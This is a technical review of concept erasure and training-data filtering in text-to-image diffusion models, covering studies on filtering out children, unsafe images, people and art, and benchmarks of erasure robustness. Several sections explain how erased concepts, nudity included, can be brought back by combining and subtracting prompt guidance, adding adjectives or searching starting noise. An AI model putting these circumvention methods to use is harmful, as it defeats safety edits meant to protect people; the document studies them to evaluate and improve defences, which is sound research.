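Of more than 20 automatic methods tested for finding children in captioned images, the best found 94% of the images with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. A filter with that detection rate would still leave millions of pictures of children in the billion-image collections that commercial developers use. Checking such a collection one image at a time would take at least ten years, though developers can shorten this by using many processors.

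The team then trained models from scratch on two collections, CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34 million images containing human faces). For each collection, they trained one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with otherwise identical training. They estimate that the filter left about 9,800 images of children in CC3M (roughly 0.6% of the remaining data) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (roughly 2%), where it caught only 87% of such images.

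More than 1,100 people rated the results, with at least three ratings for each image. The team counted a rating as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. From the success rate r, they calculated how many attempts it would take to have a 95% chance of at least one success. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the requirement is

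1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

With r = 0.23, 11 attempts give a 94.4% chance and 12 give 95.7%, so the answer is 12. That is the number for the filtered model trained on the smaller collection. The one trained on the larger collection needed nine, which corresponds to a success rate of about 30%. For the number to reach 1,000, the rate would have to fall to 0.3%. (The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.)

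The filter made the combination only slightly harder to produce, but it had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Under ordinary prompting, after adjustment for style and quality, people in the filtered models' successful images looked older than those in the unfiltered models' images, by 7.9 years with the smaller training collection and 7.3 years with the larger one. Their average apparent age was about 15, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. After further training, the filtered models needed almost as few attempts as the unfiltered ones, and the age difference fell to about three years. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, whose users can change the weights.

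These results are important for child safety, but they provide little evidence about recomposition. The filtered models were trained on thousands of images of children, so they did not have to build a child from parts. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimate that a model can imitate a particular face or artistic style after 200 to 600 training images. A category such as "child" varies more than a single face and may require more images, but even the smaller collection retained about 16 times as many images of children as the upper estimate.

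The text encoder is another source of knowledge. The team trained only the denoising network from scratch, as developers usually do, and reused CLIP's text encoder, which had been trained on separate captioned pictures. The encoder could therefore still give the new network information about how "child" relates to other words, even though the network had to learn what to draw. The component that compresses and expands the pictures was also pretrained.

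The change in apparent age could mean that the models extrapolated from young adults, or that the detector missed teenagers more often than small children and the models learned from the older children left in the training data. A perfect filter would help separate the two explanations, and the Pokémon test was the closest the team came to one.

Glasses are also easy to add, since they appear on many faces and change little else in a picture. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex and that they can't confirm whether their substitute behaves like it. The figure of 12 attempts applies only to children with glasses in these models.

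### What disappears along with the target

A filter removes whole pictures, so it also removes whatever else they show. To measure this, Creţu and colleagues prompted each model 50 times each for "playground", "mother" and "woman", concepts that often appear with children.

The filtered model trained on LAION-Face produced far fewer recognisable playgrounds, while the one trained on CC3M showed no significant loss. According to the team, every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and a face in a playground usually belongs to a child, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

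The filtered models drew mothers about 12 years older when trained on CC3M and 9 years older when trained on LAION-Face. On LAION-Face, mothers also appeared more often in paintings or other stylised pictures. On CC3M, raters were more confident that the pictures showed an adult woman, perhaps because fewer of them included children. A second filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of these changes but caused others, including a loss of playgrounds on CC3M. A standard measure of overall image quality barely reflected these changes.

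Such losses also complicate tests of recomposition. If a filter for zebras also removed most pictures of savannahs and many of horses, a model that failed to draw a zebra might lack one of the component concepts rather than the ability to combine them.

### Unsafe pictures from safe training data

In a stricter test of filtering, a model still produced unsafe images after they had been filtered out of its training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on collections in which an automatic classifier rated between 0% and 9.6% of the images unsafe, in categories including nudity, violence, weapons, hate and disasters. The classifier flagged 26.4% of the model's output when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, and 16.6% when none were. Nearly all the flagged images came from prompts designed to produce unsafe images, since only about 1%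 of the output from ordinary prompts was flagged, whatever the training data.

Unsafe images missed by the filter could explain part of this. A majority of three other classifiers judged about 1% of the supposedly clean collection, nearly 80,000 images, to be unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this is far too little to explain the result. But in their own experiments, adding 1.2% of unsafe images raised the unsafe output by four percentage points, so small amounts matter. Their better evidence comes from a model trained only on images that all four classifiers had passed, whose rate of unsafe output was still 13.6%.

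The text encoder also contributed, since the rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6% with an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining 9.6% mainly to the image network's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones. They reach this conclusion by ruling out alternatives and don't trace any particular picture to its parts. The rate also depends heavily on which of the four classifiers is used, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same model.

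The differences between categories make composition more plausible for some kinds of content than for others. Nudity and sexual content increased strongly with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see what nudity looks like, whereas humiliation or hate depends on the context of a scene. If they are right, a model can assemble a concept that is an arrangement of ordinary things, but needs examples of one with a distinctive appearance. A zebra falls in between, because its coat looks much like other stripes but its mane and tail are distinctive.

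Another of their results points to composition. When they trained the clean model further on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers rated safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model can hardly have learned unsafe content from those photographs. Friedrich and colleagues think it became more capable and realistic, and so rendered more of what the prompts described.

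### A generator without people

In 2021 OpenAI released a small version of its image generator GLIDE that it had trained without pictures of people. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (*GLIDE*, 2021) built a classifier to remove people and human-like objects from several hundred million images. They checked a sample of about 1,000 images and found no people that the classifier had missed. But a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, which would amount to hundreds of thousands of pictures.

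Even so, the model didn't produce a single recognisable person when the team tried to elicit one. There are several possible reasons why this result is stronger than the one for children with glasses. The filter covered everyone, so the model couldn't start from adults and make them look younger. It also covered human-like objects, which presumably removed most statues and dolls. That left little from which to compose a person, apart from clothes and perhaps animal faces.

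The filtered model was also worse at combining things in general. A model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data was much better at unusual scenes, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The filtered model had more trouble even with an orange triangle, which the team attributed to its smaller dataset. It may therefore have failed to compose people partly because it was bad at composing anything unusual.

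The team paired the model with a CLIP network trained on images that included people. The program repeatedly adjusts the unfinished picture to raise its CLIP score for the prompt. Given the prompt "a happy person", the pair could produce face-like shapes, and in other tests some recognisable expressions. Most of the information about faces must have come from CLIP, since CLIP gave results at least as good with a different public generator. An image network trained without pictures of people can apparently still draw something like a face if another network guides it. The team didn't go on to train the model on pictures of people, so we don't know how quickly it would have learned to draw them.

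### A generator without art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested a model before and after it had seen examples of art. They first trained it on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained paintings, drawings or other art. In 10,000 images, they found 315 with some kind of art before filtering and 71 (0.71%) after. Most of the 71 showed sculptures, logos and installations, and none showed paintings.

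They also replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. BERT may well contain the fact that van Gogh painted sunflowers, but it was never trained on a picture of them. The team trained the other components from scratch too, so the model had almost no source of knowledge about what paintings look like.

Before it was given any examples of van Gogh's work, the art-free model couldn't imitate his style. Textual inversion with his paintings brought out the style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the art-free model. The art-free model probably had many elements of the style, since photographs contain plenty of swirls, bright colours and rough textures, but textual inversion did not combine them.

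The team then trained a small add-on to the art-free model for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 of the artist's paintings. When people compared the results with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 76.2% preferred the art-free model's. The comparison favored the art-free model, because it had just trained on the paintings while Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. With an add-on of its own, Stable Diffusion performed about as well as the art-free model. When Stable Diffusion instead used a technique that copies the style of an example, people chose the art-free model only 31.5% of the time. That technique worked poorly on the art-free model, so earlier exposure to art seems to help with some methods.

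Ren and colleagues estimated which training images contributed most to particular generated images. For an image in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings. For one in the style of Matisse and one in the style of Lichtenstein, all five were photographs from the original training set. The method is approximate, but it suggests that the model built the new styles partly from visual patterns it had already learned from photographs, which left less for the add-on to learn.

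The team also trained an add-on on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He thought the compositions were weak but recognised his own gradations and shapes, and said people who knew his work would too. The model had never seen a painting before those 11. A few examples were enough for it to reuse what it had learned from photographs, which it had been unable to do without examples, at least for van Gogh.

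## Rebuilding an erased zebra by adding and subtracting guidance

Unlike the filtered models, an edited model was trained on its target, so the edit has to suppress something the model has already learned. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) gave the first explicit argument that composition can undo such an edit. The edited model no longer gives useful guidance for "zebra", but it may still give useful guidance for "a cake in the shape of zebra" and for "a cake". Subtracting the second from the first should leave roughly the guidance that the edit removed.

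### Adding the guidance of several prompts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, introduced the technique behind this method, composable diffusion, to help image generators with complicated scenes. Instead of describing the whole scene in one prompt, the user splits it into several, and the program adds up their guidance at every denoising step:

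ε̂(x,t) = ε(x,t) + w₁[ε(x,c₁,t) − ε(x,t)] + … + w_n[ε(x,c_n,t) − ε(x,t)]

Each bracket is the guidance from one prompt, and the number w in front of it sets the strength of that guidance. With a single prompt, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. To keep something out of the picture, the program subtracts the guidance from its prompt. Liu and colleagues always pair a subtraction with a positive prompt, because "not dark" could mean a bright picture or random noise.

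The formula follows from Bayes' rule and one assumption, namely that once the picture is given, whether one prompt fits it doesn't depend on whether another does. The probability of a picture x is then

p(x | c₁, …, c_n) ∝ p(x) × [p(x | c₁)/p(x)] × … × [p(x | c_n)/p(x)]

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a model on scenes of simple objects, with labels that gave the position of only one object per picture. The model succeeded in 86.4% of pictures when asked for an object at one position, 59.2% when asked for objects at two positions, and 31.4% at three. The best earlier method succeeded in 7.3% at three positions. If the errors were independent, the model would have succeeded in 75% of pictures with two objects and 65% with three, so adding guidance evidently causes additional errors.

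With ordinary text prompts, the method failed to produce an object with the shape of a bird and the colours of a flower, or one with the shape of a sofa and a dog's fur. A striped horse would likewise take its shape from one prompt and its surface from another. The method also failed when one of the prompts asked for a person. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the generator, GLIDE, which OpenAI had trained without pictures of people, so adding guidance did not make up for a concept the model had never learned.

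### How a difference can recover the lost guidance

Petsiuk and Saenko write g(c) for the guidance of a prompt c and assume that it is roughly linear:

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b)

Here a + b stands for a prompt that combines two concepts. For example, the guidance for "sports car" should be close to the guidance for "car" plus the guidance for "fast". In earlier experiments, adding "fast" to a prompt for a car produced a sports car and subtracting it produced a bulkier car, which gives the assumption some support. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar, arguing that each concept corresponds to its own set of directions in the model's output, whatever the architecture. It also found that isolating those directions changes a concept more cleanly than adding and subtracting whole predictions, so simple sums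 probably cause some unwanted changes.

The argument also needs an account of how an erasure affects prompts other than its target. Petsiuk and Saenko describe the edited model's guidance as a mixture of the original guidance g\* and the replacement output y₀ that the erasure prescribes for the target:

g(c) = λ(c) y₀ + [1 − λ(c)] g\*(c)

The number λ(c) measures how strongly the edit affects the prompt c, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Since the erasure methods train the model only on the target c_t, or on it and a few neighbours, the two researchers hypothesise that the effect fades with distance:

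λ(c) = exp(−|c − c_t| / σ²)

where σ controls how quickly it fades.

In a toy example, two numbers describe the guidance. The first is how strongly it pushes towards a zebra, and the second is how strongly it pushes towards a cake. Suppose that the erasure replaces the guidance for "zebra" with (0, 0), and that the erasure's effect is 10% at "zebra-shaped cake" and 2% at "cake".

| Prompt | Original guidance | λ | Guidance after the edit |
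|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| zebra-shaped cake | (1, 1) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.9) |
| cake | (0, 1) | 0.02 | (0, 0.98) |

Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives (0.9, −0.08). This is 90% of the lost zebra guidance, with a slight push away from cakes. Its direction is about 5 degrees off the original.

The general formula shows what the method depends on. If a is the value of λ at the combined prompt and b is its value at "cake", the difference is

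(1 − a) g\*(zebra) + (a − b) [y₀ − g\*(cake)]

The first part is the zebra guidance, somewhat weakened, and the rest is an error that disappears if the edit affects both prompts equally. Petsiuk and Saenko prove that the difference approaches the original zebra guidance as the distance between "cake" and "zebra" grows without limit. Real prompts are only finitely far apart, but the method mainly requires a to be well below 1, because stronger guidance can compensate for the weakening. If the edit affected "zebra-shaped cake" almost as much as "zebra", with a = 0.95, the difference would be (0.05, −0.93), which would mostly steer the image away from cakes. The choice of replacement matters much less. If the erasure reversed the zebra guidance to (−1, 0), as ESD does at a strength of 1, the method would still recover (0.82, −0.08).

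The prompt describes a cake in the shape of a zebra, rather than a cake and a zebra, because this wording keeps the combined prompt closer to "cake" and further from the erased concept. When "a cake" was not subtracted, the pictures tended to include a cake, sometimes with no trace of the target.

Several such detours can be combined. Petsiuk and Saenko also used the difference between "text that reads zebra" and "text, written", and between "a song about zebra" and "a song". In the toy model, three detours would add up to 2.7 times the original zebra guidance, while their errors would point in different directions and remain small.

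Another version exploits the replacement concept. Suppose that concept ablation has trained the model to respond to "zebra" as it does to "horse". If the edit left "horse" itself unchanged, then

g(zebra) − g(horse) = [1 − λ(zebra)] × [g\*(zebra) − g\*(horse)]

Even if the edit is 90% complete, the remaining 10% points from horses towards zebras, and the program can amplify it. This version works only if the erasure is incomplete at the target itself. It also works badly if the replacement is a broader category that includes the target. If "robot" replaces R2-D2, for example, pushing the picture away from robots also pushes it away from R2-D2. Petsiuk and Saenko therefore recommend broad replacements to make an erasure resist this version.

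### Tests on fifteen erased concepts

The researchers tested three versions of the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One used only the cake detour, one combined the cake, text and song detours, and one subtracted the replacement. They erased 15 concepts, one at a time, using ESD, UCE and concept ablation. They ran concept ablation for the recommended 100 training steps and also for 200, which made the erasure stronger. Ten of the concepts were the objects from the ESD tests, including golf balls, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. The other five were zebras, academic gowns, paper towels, R2-D2 and Snoopy.

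ChatGPT wrote 20 prompts for each concept, and the team generated five images per prompt. To generate a zebra in a field, for example, the program started with the guidance from the ordinary prompt, added the guidance for the zebra-shaped cake, and subtracted the guidance for a plain cake.

The method needs only a program or online service that accepts several prompts and lets the user add or subtract each one. The user doesn't have to search for special inputs or look inside the model.

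Petsiuk and Saenko judged the results by measuring what share of the edited model's images had CLIP scores above a given percentile of the unedited model's scores. At the 90th percentile, the unedited model's rate is 10% by definition, so an edited model with a rate of 5% would produce such strong matches half as often. They did not use the average score because two images that each score 0.5 have the same average as one that scores 0.1 and one that scores 0.9, although only the second pair may contain a clear picture of the target.

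Averaged over all concepts, the extra guidance raised the rate at every reported threshold. It worked best against concept ablation with 100 training steps, and still brought targets back after 200 steps, but less often. ESD and UCE suppressed the targets more thoroughly, though they apparently made other images somewhat worse. The extra guidance still raised their rates many times over, in some cases producing several images above the threshold where ordinary prompts had produced none. For zebras after 100 steps of ablation, subtracting "horse" gave many high scores, and the highest-scoring images showed zebras. The same approach also weakened the erasure of nudity by three methods, according to an automatic detector.

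Gandikota and colleagues had presented ESD as hard to circumvent even for people with access to the model's weights. These results count against that claim, but they leave some doubt about how much of the recovery comes from the arithmetic. Each added prompt increases the total guidance, and the experiments don't test the edited model on the ordinary prompt at greater strength. Part of the effect might come from amplifying a faint remainder of the zebra. The CLIP score is also a loose measure here because CLIP responds to writing in a picture. An image that shows the word "zebra" may score well, and one of the detours asks for such text.

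The distance hypothesis is also less certain than the method's success might suggest, because Petsiuk and Saenko don't measure λ at different distances. Many other patterns would produce the same results, as long as the edit has less effect on "zebra-shaped cake" than on "zebra". Describing the edit by a single number also assumes that the new guidance always lies on a straight line between the original and the replacement, which training doesn't guarantee. The formula fits UCE particularly poorly. UCE changes the matrices that turn word embeddings into keys and values, so its immediate effect on a word depends on the direction and length of that word's embedding and doesn't necessarily fade with distance from the target. This may be one reason UCE held up better against the method than concept ablation did.

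### Why the zebra did not come from a horse and stripes

The word "zebra" appears both in the ordinary prompt and in the detour, which subtracts the guidance for "a cake" from the guidance for "a cake in the shape of zebra". The difference can contain zebra guidance only if the model retains information about what a zebra-shaped cake looks like. In a model trained without images of zebras, the two cake prompts would presumably produce much the same guidance, and the subtraction would leave almost nothing.

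So the experiment provides good evidence of residual knowledge but little evidence about recomposition. The edit was local, since the model lost its normal response to "zebra" but kept much of what it had learned about zebras, and slightly different prompts could still reach that knowledge. The prompts were plain text and weren't optimised against the model, so they can't have supplied the details of a zebra's appearance.

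A test of recomposition would add the guidance for "horse" to the guidance for "black and white stripes", without naming zebras in any prompt. This ought to work if guidance were truly linear, just as "car" plus "fast" gives a sports car. Petsiuk and Saenko raise this possibility when they point out that erasure methods assume the parts will somehow adjust when the whole is erased, but their experiments with objects keep the target's name in the prompts. In a preprint of the paper, they suggest avoiding the word "zebra" by subtracting "Pokemon" from "Zebstrika", the name of a zebra-like Pokémon. However, a model that can draw Zebstrika has probably seen pictures of it, so this wouldn't show that a zebra can be built from a horse and stripes either.

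Even if adding guidance for "horse" and "stripes" produces a zebra, the model could be drawing on zebras it still stores. Adding guidance favours images that are likely under both prompts, and photographs of zebras fit both. Only the comparison with a model never trained on zebras could rule this out.

### When adding guidance fails

If such a test failed, the method of adding guidance might be at fault instead of the model. The formula from Liu and colleagues combines the probabilities of finished pictures, but during generation the program works with noisy ones. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed that combining the probabilities of noisy pictures gives a different result. The correct procedure would select the pictures that fit both prompts and then add noise, whereas summing the guidance amounts to adding noise to each prompt's pictures separately and then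 combining them.

Suppose pictures lie along a line. One prompt allows those at positions 0 and 10, and another allows those at 0 and 2, so only the picture at 0 fits both. Under heavy noise, however, each pair blurs into a single hump, centred at 5 for the first prompt and at 1 for the second. Multiplying the humps gives a peak near 3, so the early steps of generation move toward the wrong position, and the later steps may not correct the mistake.

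Du and colleagues reduced this problem by taking several corrective steps at each noise level. They tested it on pictures with up to five objects at requested positions. With five objects, the ordinary procedure placed all of them correctly in 57.4% of pictures, and the best corrective procedure for the same model did so in 62.3%. A redesigned model that also estimates how probable each picture is, up to a constant factor, allowed more accurate corrections and reached 72.7%. The corrections can make generation five times slower. In a simpler test, dividing the ordinary procedure into more steps didn't solve the problem.

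They conclude that the sampling procedure, not the model, causes these failures. Petsiuk and Saenko used ordinary samplers, so their results may underestimate how much the edited models retained.

Some sums fail even with better sampling. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, one of the papers behind the locality theory described earlier, predicts that sums work when each prompt controls its own features of the picture without changing the others. In a demonstration with SDXL, adding "photo, with red hat" to "photo of a dog" worked as intended, but adding "photo of a horse" to "photo of a dog" gave an odd result because both prompts determine the main subject.

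"Cake" and "zebra" compete in the same way to be the subject of the image, so the toy example is optimistic in assuming that their guidance adds up perfectly. Petsiuk and Saenko avoid part of this problem by putting both words into one prompt and letting the network combine them, so that only the subtraction relies on arithmetic. "Horse" and "stripes" should interfere with each other less, provided the model treats stripes as a property of the coat rather than as a separate subject, such as striped wallpaper.

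The result also depends on the baseline against which each prompt's guidance is measured. The usual baseline is the model's prediction for an empty prompt, which reflects all its training pictures. In experiments supporting the locality theory, models were trained on scenes with a single object and then used to combine several. With an empty scene as the baseline, the sums produced several objects, though this became unreliable as the number grew. With the average training picture as the baseline, which also contained one object, the sums often produced no objects.

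Bayes' rule helps explain why, since it can only select from pictures the model already gives some probability, and no training picture had two objects. Likewise, if no training picture shows a striped horse, Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect one from adding "horse" and "stripes". A new combination works only if the model represents the parts separately enough. The average baseline did better when each training picture contained several objects. Many photographs do, which may be why summing prompts often works with large models.

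Even when the parts are separate, the model may not be able to generate their combination. In another of the team's experiments, guidance for yellow objects combined well with guidance for blue, cyan and magenta objects, but not with guidance for red, green, brown or gray ones, although in theory all the pairs should have been possible. More sophisticated samplers also failed on the difficult pairs, so the corrections that Du and colleagues propose don't always help.

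### Defences that reach beyond the target

Petsiuk and Saenko conclude that an erasure has to change the model's guidance for all prompts to resist their method. Until erasures do this, they recommend that developers in high-risk settings also filter the images a model produces.

Not every global change would work as a defence. On a poster about the paper, the researchers contrast the usual local edit with a global one, g(c) ← g\*(c) − g\*(c_t), which subtracts the target's original guidance from that of every prompt. Taken literally, this wouldn't stop their own method, because a change that is the same for all prompts cancels out when one prompt's guidance is subtracted from another's. In the toy example, "zebra-shaped cake" becomes (0, 1) and "cake" becomes (−1, 1), and the difference between them is still (1, 0), the full zebra guidance. A successful defence would have to remove the zebra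 part only from prompts that contain it, turning (1, 1) into (0, 1) but leaving "cake" at (0, 1). This is easy with two numbers but harder in a real network, where zebras share many features with horses.

Editing the text encoder is one way to affect many prompts at once, since all of them pass through it. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) do this with SLUG in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*. They look for a single layer that matters a lot for the target and that they can change with little effect on other concepts. They compute the direction of the change once, then search for the right step size. They report that SLUG was robust when they tested it against Petsiuk and Saenko's method.

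That is encouraging because it suggests that an erasure can also cover prompts that combine the target's name with other words. But SLUG leaves Stable Diffusion's image network unchanged, so the network may still contain everything it learned about zebras, behind an encoder that no longer translates the word properly.

Other defences have faced different tests. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) reports resistance to learned word embeddings and to an adversarial prompt that defeated seven other methods. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) adds neighbouring concepts and paraphrases to such tests. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares nine erasure methods under five attacks, none of which adds or subtracts the guidance of several prompts. One attack leaves the prompt unchanged and searches for starting noise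 that makes the edited model generate the erased concept. It succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight existing methods, and 97% of the time against one. An erasure that covers every wording of a prompt could therefore still fail against this kind of attack.

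## Erased objects that return with an adjective or as a subtype

Putting an adjective before an erased object's name, or asking for a particular kind of that object, can sometimes bring it back without any arithmetic on guidance. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) to measure how often this happens.

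### How the benchmark works

SEE uses 79 everyday objects, such as birds, couches and toothbrushes, from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Each prompt follows the pattern "an image of a [size] [colour] [material] [object]". The size is small, medium or large, the colour is red, green or blue, and the material is wooden, rubber or metallic. A prompt can leave out any of these adjectives, so each slot has four options and each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts: one with the bare name, 9 with one adjective, 27 with two and 27 with three. The team generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts across all 79 objects, or 20,224 images per model.

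They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD, UCE, RECE and AdvUnlearn appeared earlier in this report. The other two are MACE, the method from the paper with the puppy experiment, and SPM, which attaches small add-on modules to the network. Tests of four of the methods on versions 1.5 and 2.1 gave similar results.

CLIP classified the images by choosing the best-fitting label, and three vision-language models answered questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The four models' results mostly agreed to within about three percentage points.

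Saha and colleagues count an erasure as complete only if it covers the whole "erase set", meaning the target and everything below it in a hierarchy. For "car", the set includes "red car" and "small red wooden car". For "vehicle", it also includes cars, buses, bicycles and all their variants. The model should still be able to draw everything outside the set.

### "Red bird" after erasing "bird"

Before editing, the objects in the erase set appeared in about 92% of images. After editing, they still appeared in 23% to 35%, depending on the method and the judge. RECE had the lowest rate and SPM the highest. The bare name seldom produced the object, but the rate rose as the prompt moved further from that name. In one example, all the methods suppressed "bird", but models edited with each method still generated a red bird. These averages mostly reflect long phrases, because 54 of each object's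 64 prompts contain two or three adjectives.

The average also hides large differences between objects. With SPM, teddy bears still appeared in 86% of images and forks in 21%. Part of this gap existed before the edit, since the original model drew a recognisable fork in 37% of images and a teddy bear in 97%. But SPM also removed a larger share of the forks (43%) than of the teddy bears (12%).

The edits also damaged objects they should have left alone. The success rate for these fell from 92% to between 53% and 68%, with the largest drops for objects most similar to the target. Erasing "cup" reduced the success rate for wine glasses from 91% to less than 50%, and after erasing "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. An edit's effect therefore seems to weaken as objects become less similar to the target, instead of following categories, so it misses some red birds and affects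 some wine glasses. Petsiuk and Saenko assumed roughly this pattern in their argument about guidance but did not measure it.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) casts some doubt on how much a single adjective matters. It used the same 79 objects and compared each bare name with ten prefixed versions, such as "cute cat" for "cat". After erasure with ESD, the object appeared in 10% of images with the bare name and 9% with a prefix. The figures were 17% and 13% for UCE, and 1% and 2% for MACE. Prefixes made the unedited model less likely to draw the object (76% instead of 94%), but even after adjusting for that, they made little difference in the erased models.

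The results may be compatible, since SEE adds up to three adjectives and EMMA adds one prefix. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because MACE's rate was 29% on SEE and 2% with EMMA's prefixes. The teams also used different classifiers and may have set up the erasures differently. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that some longer phrases bring an erased object back.

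### How a longer phrase can reach the erased object

The word "red" doesn't supply a beak or wings, so a model that still draws a red bird after "bird" is erased must have retained what birds look like. The image comes mostly from this residual knowledge, not from recomposition. This leaves the question of how the prompt still triggers that knowledge.

One route may be through the neighbouring words, because the text encoder mixes some of the object's meaning into them. In the MACE paper, Lu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of other objects' names, as they had done with "puppy". The objects still appeared, and the attention maps of the remaining tokens showed their outlines. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so each embedding can reflect only its own token and earlier ones. Every token after "bird" can therefore carry information about birds, including the end marker, which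 Stable Diffusion repeats dozens of times to fill up a short prompt.

The mixing also changes the embedding of the name itself, since "bird" comes after "red" and absorbs some of its meaning. UCE provides a simple illustration of why this matters. Its edit makes W c ≈ W_old c\*, where c is the embedding of "bird" and c\* that of its replacement. Suppose that the embedding of "bird" in the longer phrase is c′ = a c + r, a multiple of the original embedding plus a remainder. Because W is linear, the edited model computes

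W c′ ≈ a W_old c\* + W r

The first term contains only the replacement, but the edit was not fitted to r. If r contains information about birds, some of it can still reach the image network. Adding adjectives usually makes r larger.

SEE reports that when an erased horse or couch came back in the edited models, the attention for its name was scattered across the picture. In an unedited model, that attention is concentrated where the object appears. The scattering would make sense if other tokens were producing the object, but Saha and colleagues didn't replace tokens in the edited models to check.

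MACE is designed to remove information about the erased object from neighbouring words. In a prompt about an airplane, it first makes the other words produce the keys and values they would produce if the prompt were about the sky. It then trains a small add-on that weakens the attention for "airplane" itself in the part of the picture where the airplane would be. If neighbouring words were the main reason for the red birds, MACE should do much better on SEE than UCE, which has no such step. It did only slightly better, at 29% to UCE's 30%. Either this step works poorly for longer phrases, or the objects return mainly by another route, such as the altered embedding of their own name. The two adversarial methods, RECE and AdvUnlearn, did best, at 23% and 25%.

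### Adjectives that move to another object

SEE also tests prompts with two objects, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". After "couch" was erased, one edited model drew two blue potted plants. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. The second object had the erased object's attribute in 35% of images from the unedited model, compared with 52% (UCE) to 61% (SPM) after editing. In another example, the attention for "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

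Size has the highest rates after editing, and the team reports that it leaks most. But the unedited model already scored 55% on size, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether a donut is large. The rate for colour rose more consistently, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

Some leakage is expected, because if "couch" no longer has any effect, "blue" is still in the prompt and the plant is the only object left to colour. Leakage is still more informative about recomposition than the red birds, because it shows that a model can lose an object, keep its attributes and attach them to something else. Given "a striped zebra and a horse", a model without "zebra" might put the stripes on the horse. SEE doesn't include patterns such as stripes, so it can't show how often that would happen.

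### Erasing every variant

If a model still draws a red couch after "couch" is erased, an obvious remedy is to erase "red couch" too. Saha and colleagues tried erasing every phrase in the erase set, either all at once or one after another. When they erased all 63 variants at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the phrases one after another worked much better. In the examples shown, none of the resulting models drew a teddy bear, though those edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch.

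The first approach failed even though its list included every phrase in the test, which is evidence against a simple scope gap. But it may also have failed because the edit was poor. Lu and colleagues warn that erasing many concepts in parallel causes the changes to interfere, while erasing them in sequence tends to make a model forget other things. The sequential approach may therefore have worked partly by damaging the model. Saha and colleagues report how often the target appeared after these repeated edits, but not how well the models could still draw anything else. This omission matters because even ordinary erasures reduced success on other objects by about a quarter or more.

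### Asking for a car after erasing "vehicle"

In a separate test, the team erased each of COCO's 11 broad classes and then prompted for images of the objects in it, with and without adjectives. Seven of the classes were still recognisable in more than 80% of images, whichever method the team used. (The paper's text counts eight, but its detailed results support only seven.) For "vehicle", the rate was 92% to 95%, compared with 96% before editing, so the erasure had almost no effect on cars, buses and bicycles.

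The cars' survival isn't very surprising, because nobody had edited "car". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the effect of erasing one concept remains "sparse and localized" whatever concept replaces it. Its experiments erased narrower concepts, such as a breed of dog, but the same is probably true of broad ones. If so, the cars survived because the edit's scope didn't include them.

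Adding the missing names would test this, and *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does roughly that with a method called HGSS. HGSS leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead edits each prompt's embeddings. To decide what to remove, it looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt mentions a poodle, HGSS finds that a poodle is a mammal and subtracts "poodle" from the embeddings.

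The table shows how often CLIP still detected each erased class in SEE's images. The third column gives the lowest and highest rates among the six methods Saha and colleagues tested.

| Erased class | Before editing | Six methods | HGSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% | 6% |
| Outdoor | 91% | 89–93% | 16% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% | 2% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% | 16% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% | 4% |
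| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% | 19% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% | 4% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% | 5% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79–81% | 2% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88–91% | 10% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% | 25% |

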